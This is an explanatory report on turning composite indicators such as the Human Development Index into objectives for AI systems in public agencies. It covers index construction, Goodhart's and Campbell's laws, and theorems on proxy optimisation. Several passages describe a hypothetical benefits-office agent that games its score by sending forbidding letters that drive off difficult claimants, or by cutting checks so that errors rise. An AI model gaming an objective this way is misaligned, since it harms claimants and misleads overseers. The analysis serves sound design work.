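# Specifying objectives for AI systems in public administration through composite indicators

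## What composite indicators are and how they become objectives for AI systems

A composite indicator is a single number calculated from several measurements using a stated formula. Each measurement, such as life expectancy or the median waiting time at a benefits office, is called an indicator. Governments, international organisations and researchers build composite indicators for things that no single statistic captures, such as competitiveness, quality of governance or human development. The best-known example is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched in 1990. Officials use composite indicators to compare countries, hospitals and universities, and sometimes to decide who gets money or treatment.

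The same formula can serve as the objective of an AI system, the quantity that the system acts to raise. An optimiser (any system that searches for the action with the highest score) needs a single number to compare its options, but a public agency's goals are rarely stated as one. A composite indicator is an obvious way to provide that number.

### Building a score

The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It divides the work into ten steps. The six most important tasks are defining the concept, choosing indicators, normalising, weighting and aggregating them, and testing the result. The other steps are filling gaps in the data, studying how the indicators correlate, breaking the finished score down into its parts, comparing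 it with other published measures, and presenting it.

The HDI has few enough parts to show all of this. Its concept of human development has three dimensions: a long and healthy life, knowledge, and a decent standard of living. Four indicators stand in for them. Since years and dollars cannot be added together, the builder next normalises, which means putting every indicator on a common scale. For each indicator UNDP sets two goalposts, the values that count as 0 and as 1, and computes

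index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the case of Benin, with data for 2023:

| Indicator | Goalposts | Benin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 and 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 and 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 and 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
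| National income per person (2021 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power) | 100 and 75,000 | 3,806 | 0.550 |

The formula uses the logarithm of income, so each extra dollar counts for less as a country gets richer. The goalposts are judgements, and some are better grounded than others. The floor for life expectancy is 20 years because no country fell below that in the twentieth century. The income ceiling prevents income above 75,000 dollars a head from adding to the score, and nine countries were above it in 2023.

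Weighting and aggregation turn the indices into one number. UNDP averages the two schooling indices, which gives Benin 0.396 for education, and then takes the geometric mean of the three dimensions:

HDI = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515.

The three dimensions carry equal weight and are combined with a geometric mean, which makes a very low result on one harder to offset with good results on the others. Most composite indicators use a weighted arithmetic average, in which a good result on one indicator offsets a bad result on another at a fixed rate.

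Finally, the builder tests the score by recomputing it under other defensible choices, such as leaving out an indicator or changing the weights, and checking whether the results hold.

None of these choices follows from the data alone. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, call both the selection of the HDI's three dimensions and their equal weighting normative, meaning that they depend on a system of values. According to the OECD manual, constructing a composite indicator owes more to the modeller's craftsmanship than to accepted scientific rules, and the indicator is justified by its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance by peers. An indicator justified for one purpose may therefore not be justified for another.

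### The spread of composite scores

The HDI's proponents wanted it to replace income per person as the measure of a society's progress. Many similar indicators followed, on subjects from innovation to press freedom, and one review had counted more than 160 composite indicators by 2006. Their builders used such different methods that participants at a JRC and OECD workshop in spring 2003 asked for international guidelines. The two bodies presented the main elements at a second workshop in Paris in February 2004, published a first version as an OECD working paper in 2005, and issued the revised manual in 2008. Paruolo and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "composite indicators" and got 992 matches in October 2005 and 5,340 in December 2010, though such counts mix real use with academic fashion.

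Public bodies differ on whether to combine wellbeing indicators into a single figure. Bhutan's government plans with a Gross National Happiness index that combines nine equally weighted domains. The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics measures national wellbeing across a similar range of subjects but reports the results as a dashboard of separate indicators. *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*, a survey by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, includes both. Statisticians have long disagreed about aggregation. Its supporters want a single figure that journalists and ministers will notice, while its opponents think the weights are arbitrary and would stop at a good set of indicators. Using an optimiser makes the opponents' position harder to maintain, because a system that must choose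 between two plans will trade the indicators off against each other, whether or not anyone has specified the rates at which it should do so.

### Reading, allocating, optimising

How much the weaknesses of a score matter depends on how hard someone pushes on it.

The most limited use of a composite indicator is as a ranking for people to read. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rated 195 countries' preparedness for epidemics using 140 questions, and the United States came first with 83.5 out of 100. In late February 2020, President Donald Trump cited that rank as a sign that the country was ready for Covid-19. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman, 2020) compared the index with the course of the pandemic up to June 2020. The United States and the United Kingdom, ranked first and second, were among the worst hit, and only 20 of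 178 countries were within 20 places of their predicted rank. This evidence is rough because the comparison was made early in the pandemic and testing varied between countries. Kaiser and colleagues also found little sign that governments had based policy on the index. A bad ranking does harm through its readers, who may be falsely reassured but may also check its components, question its weights or ignore it.

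When a composite indicator serves as an allocation rule, nobody interprets the score in each individual case. Institutions use composite indicators to decide which countries may borrow from international loan programmes, as Paruolo and colleagues mention, and in the United States a composite score ranks patients waiting for a donor lung. Officials set the formula in advance, and a difference of a few points can then decide who is served. This gives people who stand to gain a reason to learn what changes the score. The rule itself, however, only sorts the cases submitted and does not search for ways to raise the scores.

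An optimiser searches for the outcome that scores highest on an objective function, which is code its designers write to assign a number to any hypothetical outcome. For example, a benefits agency might give an AI agent a score made up of waiting times, error rates and claimants' satisfaction, and let it schedule staff, sort claims and draft letters. The agent predicts how each available plan would change the score, carries out the best one, observes the result and repeats the process. It may find that adding staff on Monday mornings shortens the queue, or that sending a forbidding letter does, because people with difficult claims give up and are not counted in any of the three indicators. Both plans raise the score, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

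When a composite indicator becomes an AI system's objective, details that a reader could overlook affect what the system does. The HDI, for example, caps a country's income at 75,000 dollars a head. This matters little to someone reading a league table, but a system maximising the HDI would give no value to income above the cap. People also optimise indicators, so there is no sharp line between using one as a description and using it as an objective. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a minister who merges universities only because the most popular league table rewards size.

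The OECD manual describes composite indicators as a means of starting discussion and stimulating public interest. A score that does this well may still be unfit to steer an agent, because people can dispute a misleading ranking after it is published, but an agent will already have acted on it. If a score should be judged by its fitness for purpose, a builder who takes one from a report and uses it as an objective has to justify it again for that use.

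### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two observations from the 1970s describe what happens to a number under pressure, and neither had anything to do with AI.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when central banks were trying to steer the economy through targets for the money supply. They relied on past statistical relationships, which then broke down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74, but Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he found it remarkable that the breakdown looked worst for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he offered, as a throwaway joke, the law that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the regularity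 may be genuine but depends on the institutions in place when statisticians collected the data. The version most often quoted now, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later and broader paraphrase.

Donald Campbell, a founder of the field that evaluates public programmes, made a similar point in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented at a conference in 1974. His law holds that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The article *Campbell's Law* recounts one of his examples, a police force judged by the share of crimes it solves. Officers leave complaints unrecorded, or record them only after solving them. They also use plea bargains to press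 suspects into confessing to crimes they did not commit.

Campbell's claim is stronger than Goodhart's. Goodhart's central bankers lose a reliable indicator, whereas in Campbell's police station the policing itself gets worse and the statistics look better as a result. This second kind of damage is the more serious concern for a public agency that gives an AI agent a score as its objective, since the agent acts on services as well as records.

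### Wellbeing indices as AI objectives

The idea of giving AI systems a broad measure of human welfare to pursue is several years old. The fullest account is *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) by Jonathan Stray, then at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose funders included Facebook and Google. Stray proposed that companies identify and involve the community a system affects, choose a wellbeing metric with it, and make that metric a performance target for the product team, a term in the algorithm's objective, or both. They would then evaluate the outcome and adapt. Large systems already optimise for something, usually clicks or time spent, so leaving them alone is also a choice of objective, as Stray argued in a companion post for the Partnership on AI, *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*.

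Stray reconstructed two cases in which platforms had apparently done part of this. Facebook announced in January 2018 that its product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions". The company asked a panel of thousands of users what they had found meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and ranked posts partly by its predictions. A related change to its video product cut time spent on Facebook by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or roughly 50 million hours a day. YouTube had long pursued watch time, assuming that people who watch longer are happier. From 2015 it added satisfaction surveys, after learning that longer viewing did not always mean a good experience. When it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by half a percent and recovered within three months.

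A company can therefore change a large system's objective, with real effects, without ruining the business. By late 2020, however, neither company had published an evaluation of whether the change improved anyone's wellbeing, and Stray found no record that either had consulted its users about the choice of metric. Neither platform optimised a wellbeing index in the full sense. Facebook used active use of social media as a proxy for wellbeing, interactions that people call meaningful as a proxy for active use, and a model's predictions as a proxy for those interactions. Each substitution could introduce error. The platforms relied on proxies because established wellbeing statistics are often too expensive to collect at the necessary scale, or too remote from what the system does, a problem that any public agency would also face.

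Later work still consists of experiments and advocacy. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) described a study with Meta employees in which volunteers' Facebook feeds respond to their feedback over several months. *Better Feeds* (KGI, 2025), from an expert group on recommender systems, was still urging platforms to optimise for long-term satisfaction and wellbeing and to disclose the weights in their ranking formulas, which suggests that the practice had not become normal.

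The other early effort, the IEEE 7010 standard of May 2020, is often mentioned alongside Stray's proposal but works differently. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, describe it in *IEEE 7010* as an impact assessment. An organisation consults users and other affected people and assembles a dashboard of indicators from twelve domains of wellbeing. It then collects data before and after people start using the system, compares them with data from similar people who do not use it, improves the system and repeats the cycle. The indicators stay separate, with no formula for an algorithm to maximise. IEEE 7010 is also only a "recommended practice", a grade below a standard that sets requirements. Schiff and colleagues had no case studies to report in 2020, and Stray knew of no published example of the before-and-after comparison. In August 2026 IEEE (2020) still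 listed the standard as active, but its working group had no projects under way.

Newer proposals are closer to the composite-indicator tradition. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) scored 28 language models on seven dimensions of a good life and combined the results with a geometric mean, as the HDI does. The best models reached 72 out of 100. The score ranks models by the quality of their answers, and no system acts to raise it. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) go further by defining flourishing as a function that could enter an AI system's objective. They warn that nobody has calibrated the weights or tried the framework in the field, and that it is not a "ready-made universal reward function". To their knowledge, they are the first to bring measures of flourishing, their aggregation and the design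 of AI objectives into one framework.

Few publications therefore join the two fields, and fewer still discuss public agencies. Statisticians have decades of experience with weights, goalposts and gaming, nearly all of it with human readers and claimants. AI researchers have studied how optimisers behave when given badly chosen objectives, mostly in games, simulations and commercial products. Much of the case for or against a composite objective in government rests on inference from one body of work to the other. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives this inference some theoretical support by treating an AI system's objective function and a competitive institution's performance measure as the same kind of thing, with competitive pressure acting as optimisation pressure. The inference is safest for failures that require only an imperfect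 proxy and strong pressure to optimise it. It is weaker for failures that involved people fearing for their careers or colluding with colleagues, because those factors may not apply to an AI agent.

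## Deciding what the score should contain and what should stay outside it

### A dashboard or a single score

An agency that uses a composite score to direct an AI system assumes that its goals should be combined into one number. Opponents of aggregation prefer a dashboard of separate indicators, and their best argument is that a total hides information officials need. A benefits office's score could rise two points because queues shortened while everything else held steady, or because queues shortened much more while errors multiplied. Officials should respond differently in each case, but they can't tell from the total which one occurred.

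The best argument for aggregating is that a dashboard doesn't settle whether performance has improved overall when, for example, waiting times fall and errors rise. *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026), from the International Panel on Social Progress, argues that people who assemble a dashboard without a theory of the objective behind it find it very hard to combine the indicators later, and usually fall back on weights set by convention, such as the HDI's equal ones. It proposes starting from the theory, building the single indicator, and then breaking it down into dashboards that show what contributed to it. That order suits an AI objective better, because the system will trade the indicators off from its first day.

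The most prominent recent attempt to settle the matter is *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. The UN Secretary-General appointed the group in May 2025 to recommend a limited set of indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP). A year later it proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators covering peace, rights and the planet; current wellbeing; equity; and sustainability. A dashboard fitted the mandate, and the group values the format for locating strengths and weaknesses in particular areas. But it concedes that dashboards cannot show whether a country is better off overall, and recommends developing a few headline aggregates to publish alongside GDP.

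The members of the UN group deliberated at length but could not agree on a composite index, and they described two candidates. The first adjusts household income up or down according to how unequal the country is. The second makes further deductions where health, environmental quality or another dimension falls short of a benchmark. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) attribute the absence of a composite to the difficulty of combining unlike dimensions without arbitrary weights or unrealistic substitution between them. Their co-author Enrico Giovannini sat on the UN group. The group's report is weak evidence against aggregation as such, because its members wanted an aggregate but disagreed about which one. According to the development researchers Bizikova and Adhikari, some commentators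 think only a composite index can compete with GDP, while others warn against reducing wellbeing to a single figure.

A dashboard can show where an indicator is missing, an advantage that matters a good deal for AI objectives. The UN group marks the places where no adequate indicator exists yet. A formula cannot do this, because an indicator without data drops out and an optimiser then gives no weight to whatever it represented. The gaps are also unlikely to be random. Many participants in the group's consultations cautioned against politically sensitive or methodologically contested indicators, and the group itself preferred data that countries already produce regularly.

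### What each indicator contributes

Whether an omission does harm depends partly on how the indicator relates to the concept. In a formative model the indicators make up the concept. da Silva Vieira and colleagues write this as

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ,

where η is the concept, the x's are indicators, the γ's are coefficients and ζ is an error term. In a reflective model the arrow runs the other way. One underlying quantity causes every indicator, so that

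xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ,

with λᵢ measuring how strongly indicator i responds to the concept and εᵢ covering everything else that moves it.

Suppose a benefits office asks claimants five questions about how courteous its staff were. The answers all reflect courtesy, so dropping one question makes the score somewhat less precise but doesn't change what it measures. Waiting time, error rates and help for people who struggle to apply are formative indicators, meaning that each is a part of good service, so a score that leaves out error rates measures something else.

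Correlation does not show which of the two models applies, so dropping indicators because they move together can be a mistake. Waiting times and error rates may have risen and fallen together for years because staff shortages drove both. Waiting times alone could then describe the past with little loss. But an optimiser given only waiting times can break the link, for instance by having staff check each claim less carefully, which shortens waits while errors rise.

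Reflective indicators can also be gamed. An optimiser that can change the error term εᵢ can raise the indicator without changing the concept it measures, as when staff learn a closing phrase that raises the answer to one survey question. Redundant questions help here in a way they don't in ordinary measurement, because raising the answers to all five this way is harder than raising one.

A builder must also choose between measuring activity, such as interviews held or letters sent, and measuring outcomes, such as whether eligible people receive the right payment. The UN group includes only outcomes in its dashboard and leaves out what it calls enablers, such as technological capacity and effective governance, to keep the result easy to interpret. The usual argument for measuring outcomes is that activity can rise without anyone being better off. But outcome measures arrive late (several of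 the group's indicators lag by two to four years), and outcomes depend on many things an agency does not control.

An outcome measure also leaves an AI system free to choose its means. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish objectives that evaluate outcomes from those that evaluate the agent's actions directly. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed outcome objective leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, because specifying a safe one would take an impractical amount of information. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is harmless, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable results. The danger comes from a large space of strategies that nobody has inspected. It applies in a milder form to any agent that can write letters and redesign procedures, although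 a program that arranges staff rotas is far from the superintelligent agents the paper considers. Scoring outcomes therefore makes more sense when separate rules limit what the system may do to achieve them.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists explained why omissions from a score matter under pressure well before anyone applied the point to AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks.

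In this example, a caseworker clears claims, which the office counts, and helps people who struggle to apply, which it does not count. The value of the service is the hours spent on claims multiplied by the hours spent on help, so neither task has value without the other. On a flat salary, the caseworker is willing to work eight hours, has no preference between the tasks, and splits the day evenly as the manager asks. The value is 4 × 4 = 16. The office then adds a bonus for each claim cleared. The caseworker now works ten hours, all of them on claims, and the value is 10 × 0 = 0. Because the caseworker had no preference between the tasks, even a smaller bonus would lead them to spend all their time on claims, so the best bonus is zero even though the office counts claims perfectly.

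More generally, when two tasks compete for the same time and attention, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, so the employer may do best with a weak incentive or none. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding one can increase both. Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and reserve strong incentives for the first.

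Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI objectives to drafting contracts, since both require turning intended goals into something that can be implemented. The comparison is weaker for the flat salary, because the caseworker helped applicants without a bonus, out of habit or conscience or because the manager asked. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only the ones people program into it. A system that purely maximises a score has no reason to do unscored work, so lowering the stakes does not bring that work back. The lesson about job design carries over more easily, because an agency can give the system the parts of the work where measurable results are nearly all that matters and leave the rest to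 staff whose pay does not depend on the score.

### The missing-attribute theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about objectives that omit things a person cares about. In its model, a person cares about L attributes and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so a cost function C rises with every attribute and may not exceed zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person's true utility U depends on all L attributes, but the person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of them. The machine then raises the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

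The first result is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose the machine has stopped while a missing attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute a little would free resources that the machine could spend on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so it had not reached its maximum. The machine lowers the missing attributes only because they use resources and add nothing to its score.

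Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation platform whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the designers put only the first two in the proxy. As the system shifts resources towards those two, it can pass through the best possible point, 5, 5, 5 and 5, with a total of 20. Anyone who evaluated the system then would have called it a success. But the proxy is still rising at that point, so the system continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and the total falls to 14.1.

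The second theorem gives conditions for when minimising the missing attributes is disastrous. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of affordable states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or bad. This tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. Under that condition, if a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed proxy with any algorithm eventually drives true utility below any given level.

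In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for the second. Neth's example has two attributes, which here can stand for a benefits office's speed (x) and its help for people who struggle to apply (y). True utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below zero, and resources limit the office to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both 3.32. A system that maximises speed alone ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0. This lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 if the office started at 3 and 3, but raises it slightly, from 4, if the office started at 2 and 2, because the floor at zero limits how much help can be lost. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee harm. Neth adds that it is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can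 get, and proxies can plainly fail under those functions too.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. "Minimal Balance" holds when, in every best state, at least one attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then fails to reach a best state. The more demanding "Actual Balance" holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

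Actual Balance is the more useful of the two for an agency because officials can ask directly whether there is anything outside the score whose complete loss would outweigh the largest improvement the score could record. If there is, nobody should let a system maximise that score without further limits. Officials can answer without measuring the attribute precisely, since they need only compare the present with a world that lacks it.

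These results concern the long run and don't show how quickly things go wrong. Neth notes that the model leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour. A weak optimiser, or one that an agency stops early, may do good for as long as it runs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer guidance on choosing what to include in a proxy score that cannot cover everything. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it uses. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivities and the system wastes nothing, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility. This guarantee holds only near the starting point, so someone has to revise the list as conditions change. Neth objects that the agency would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that an agency able to do so would hardly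 need a proxy. The method is still somewhat useful as a rough rule for a first draft, because it favours the attributes most worth improving now over those with the best data.

### Scores that mention everything

The argument so far concerns proxies that leave out some attribute. A careful builder might instead include every attribute in a score that is simpler than the real goal, such as an unweighted sum when the true weights are unknown. Neth notes that the theorem does not cover this case.

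In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a proxy that rises with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. A strong optimiser of such a proxy will end up on the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. However, the frontier can include very different outcomes. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible outcomes is bounded, every point on the frontier is the unique maximum of some proxy of this kind. So if the frontier includes an outcome people would hate, some score that increases in everything they value will lead to it.

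One example is a restaurant whose AI agent has two objectives, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on both. One score that combines them is highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

The theorem establishes that bad proxies exist and gives no estimate of how often a designer would pick one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. The benefits office suggests that the frontier's shape matters a great deal. If its score includes both attributes but mistakenly counts speed double, the optimiser settles at 3.74 for speed and 2.74 for help:

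| What the system maximises | Speed (x) | Help (y) | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y, the true goal | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2x + y, speed counted double | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| x, help left out | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Getting a weight wrong by a factor of two reduces the achievable total by under 3%, while leaving help out reduces it by 36%. The frontier here curves, so each extra unit of speed requires giving up more help than the last, which keeps the optimiser away from the extremes. If the office could exchange speed for help at a constant rate, a weighted sum would push it to one end of the frontier whenever the weights differed from that rate. The objection is thus half right. Where returns diminish, including an attribute, even with a poor weight, can remove most of the danger of omitting it, but the quality of a score that includes everything still depends on its trade-off rates.

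### What can stay outside the score

An agency can protect an attribute without including it in the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine must hold every omitted attribute at its current value, and the proxy matches true utility with those values fixed, then every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. They add that this is hard to arrange when the set of attributes is large and unknown. An agency can at least require the machine to hold fixed the ones it can name.

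Legal duties and individual rights are the clearest candidates for hard constraints, which rule out some actions before the system compares scores. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP similarly holds that no metric can meaningfully capture abuses as severe as torture or forced disappearance, and that its rights indicators need to be used alongside legal commitments, qualitative monitoring and institutional safeguards.

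A practical reason to make a duty a constraint, rather than part of the score, is that a formula lets the system breach the duty in exchange for gains elsewhere. If a wrongful refusal loses one point and the staff time it saves gains two, the system will refuse. A constraint suits a duty if the agency owes it to each person separately, so that even 99% compliance wrongs someone, and if someone can check for a breach before the action takes effect. "Give written reasons for every refusal" meets both conditions, but "treat claimants fairly" needs a person to judge the case. Constraints can also conflict or leave no permissible action, so the agency needs a rule for passing such cases to an official.

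Minimum standards, such as a longest acceptable wait or a lowest acceptable level of help, suit things that people can measure and want enough of. One condition that da Silva Vieira and colleagues set for a wellbeing index is that some limits cannot be traded away. They point out that an arithmetic mean lets a high result on one dimension offset a failure on another. A builder can enforce such limits with a veto inside the formula or separately from it.

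A minimum standard in effect replaces the natural floor in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model with one that the agency picks, and the first theorem still applies. If help is outside the score, the system will push it down to the standard and keep it there. With a minimum of 2, the benefits office ends at 4 for speed and 2 for help, a total of 6, which is the same total that the office that began at 3 and 3 started with. With a minimum of 3, it reaches 6.58, close to the best possible. The agency should therefore set the standard at a level it would accept permanently, since a bare legal minimum will become the normal service. It should also apply the standard to individual cases where it can, because an average can meet the standard even when a few people wait a very long time.

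A priority ordering ranks the goals. The system compares options on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. This method suits a small number of distinct categories, as when a housing office places families with nowhere to sleep before everyone else and then goes by time on the list. It works badly with finely measured quantities. If average waiting time comes first and accuracy second, a plan that saves one second wins however many errors it causes, and ties are so rare that accuracy hardly ever counts. The usual fix is to give the first goal priority only up to a threshold, which makes it a minimum standard.

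Finally, the agency can choose not to fix the trade-off rates in advance. The system finds a set of efficient plans, discarding any that another plan beats on every indicator, and an official chooses from the rest. This is the nearest thing to a dashboard that an optimiser can work with. By the theorem of Cross and colleagues, every plan on the efficient frontier is the best under some score, so by picking a plan the official also picks a range of trade-off rates, but after seeing what they lead to.

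A menu of plans suits decisions that are few and large, such as which offices to close or how to divide next year's staff between telephone lines and home visits. Officials cannot choose from a menu for each of thousands of claims a day. With more than three or four indicators, there can be hundreds of efficient plans, and whoever shortlists them makes much of the decision. The plans are also efficient only on what the system measures, so the cheapest one may close the only office people can reach by bus. An official who knows the area may notice this, but only if the plans describe what would happen as well as how each one scored.

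## Combining indicators into one score and reading the trade-offs it implies

An AI system needs a formula that combines indicators into one score when there are too many decisions for an official to review. Any such formula sets a trade-off rate, which is the amount of one indicator needed to offset the loss of one unit of another and keep the score unchanged. Builders seldom write this rate down. It follows from the scale, weights and type of average they choose.

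### Putting indicators on a common scale

Suppose a benefits office takes 18 days on average to decide a claim. There are three common ways to convert that figure so that it can be compared with an error rate.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max, with goalposts at 40 days (0) and 0 days (1) | (40 − 18) / 40 | 0.55 |
| z-score, where offices average 20 days with a standard deviation of 5 | (20 − 18) / 5 | 0.40 |
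| Percentile rank, where 65% of offices are slower | share of slower offices | 0.65 |

The Human Development Index (HDI) uses min–max normalisation. A z-score gives the number of standard deviations between an office's value and the average, where the standard deviation measures how widely the offices' values are spread. A percentile rank keeps only the order of the offices.

The choice of scale mostly affects presentation in a published league table, but it matters more when a system acts on the scores, because the system can change the data that the scale depends on. Many builders set the min–max endpoints at the best and worst values observed. If waiting times range from 10 to 30 days and one office then slows to 70, the range triples, and a day of waiting counts for a third as much at every office. With z-scores, a system that evens out waiting times between offices shrinks the standard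 deviation, so each day of waiting counts for more. With percentile ranks, if one system runs all the offices and the agency recalculates the ranks every year, the average rank cannot change, however much faster the service becomes.

The remedy is to keep the scale fixed for as long as the system acts on it. The European Commission uses the same goalposts in each edition of its Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI) so that scores are comparable over time. In its Resilience Dashboards, the Commission ranks countries against a distribution pooled over several years. This is steadier than a yearly ranking, but da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that percentile ranks still depend on which cases are in the pool.

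If a formula with fixed goalposts cuts scores off at 0 and 1, changes beyond the goalposts don't affect the score, as with income above the HDI's cap. An office that reduces its wait from 60 days to 45 gets no credit if both waits score 0.

### What a weight means in a weighted sum

Most composite indicators add up min–max scores multiplied by weights. With two indicators, x₁ and x₂,

score = w₁ (x₁ − min₁) / range₁ + w₂ (x₂ − min₂) / range₂,

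where each range is the distance between the goalposts. One more unit of x₁ adds w₁/range₁ to the score, and one more unit of x₂ adds w₂/range₂. The loss of one unit of x₁ therefore takes

(w₁/range₁) / (w₂/range₂)

units of x₂ to repair. The weights alone do not determine the rate.

Suppose the benefits office gives speed and accuracy equal weights, with goalposts of 0 and 40 days for waiting and 0% and 20% for errors. One percentage point of errors lowers the score by 0.5/20 = 0.025, and one day of waiting lowers it by 0.5/40 = 0.0125. A system maximising this score will therefore allow one more wrong decision per hundred claims whenever that saves more than two days. If someone then lowers the upper goalpost for errors to 10% because error rates never exceed that level, one percentage point of errors becomes equivalent to four days of waiting, even though the published weights are still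 "50% speed, 50% accuracy".

Changing an indicator's goalposts can also change the rankings in real indices. *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* (Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, 2024) tests this while keeping all data and weights fixed. One of DESI's 33 indicators is the share of firms that use AI, with an upper goalpost of 75%, although the highest value in the 2022 data was Denmark's 24%. Lowering the goalpost to 39% nearly halves the range and so nearly doubles the indicator's effect on the overall score. Denmark then overtakes Finland for first place, and two other pairs of adjacently ranked countries swap places. The paper also resets the goalposts of a habitat indicator in the Environmental Performance Index, which covers 180 countries, from the theoretical limits of 0 and 1 to the observed 0.252 and 0.786. Changing this one indicator out of 40 moved some countries four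 places in the overall ranking.

Four places is a small shift in rank, and Kelemen and colleagues picked the habitat indicator partly because it was likely to show a large effect. For an optimiser, however, the ranking of existing cases matters less than the rate at which the score trades one indicator against another, and moving a goalpost changes that rate by exactly the same factor as it changes the range. A steering group that debates the weights but leaves the goalposts to a technician is therefore delegating half the decision about trade-offs.

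Trade-off rates should be stated in natural units before anyone approves the formula. A manager can answer "Would you accept one more error per hundred claims to save two days?", but "Is accuracy half of good service?" means little until someone has fixed the goalposts. The next section covers who should answer such questions. The trade-off rate also differs from an indicator's effective importance, which is how much the indicator drives differences in the score and depends on how much it varies in practice.

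### How far one result can make up for another

In a weighted sum, the trade-off rate is the same everywhere. Saving two days makes up for one more percentage point of errors, whether the office is nearly perfect or gets a fifth of its decisions wrong. Very different situations can therefore have the same total. For instance, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* introduced a Nature Relationship Index on which countries with low and with very high human development score almost the same, 0.62 and 0.61, but have different strengths.

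A builder who wants the rate to vary can use the generalised mean. For normalised indicators xⱼ, and weights that add up to 1, it is

M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p).

The exponent p sets how much compensation the formula allows. The amount of indicator k needed to offset a small loss on indicator j, per unit lost, is

(wⱼ/wₖ) × (xₖ/xⱼ)^(1−p).

When p = 1, the second factor drops out and the score is again the weighted sum. When p is below 1, the rate rises as xⱼ falls, so the lower an indicator is, the larger the gain needed in another indicator to offset a further loss. The table applies this to an office that scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for accuracy, with equal weights.

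| Mean | p | Score | Speed needed per unit of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Geometric | approaches 0 | 0.60 | 2.25 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.55 | 5.06 |
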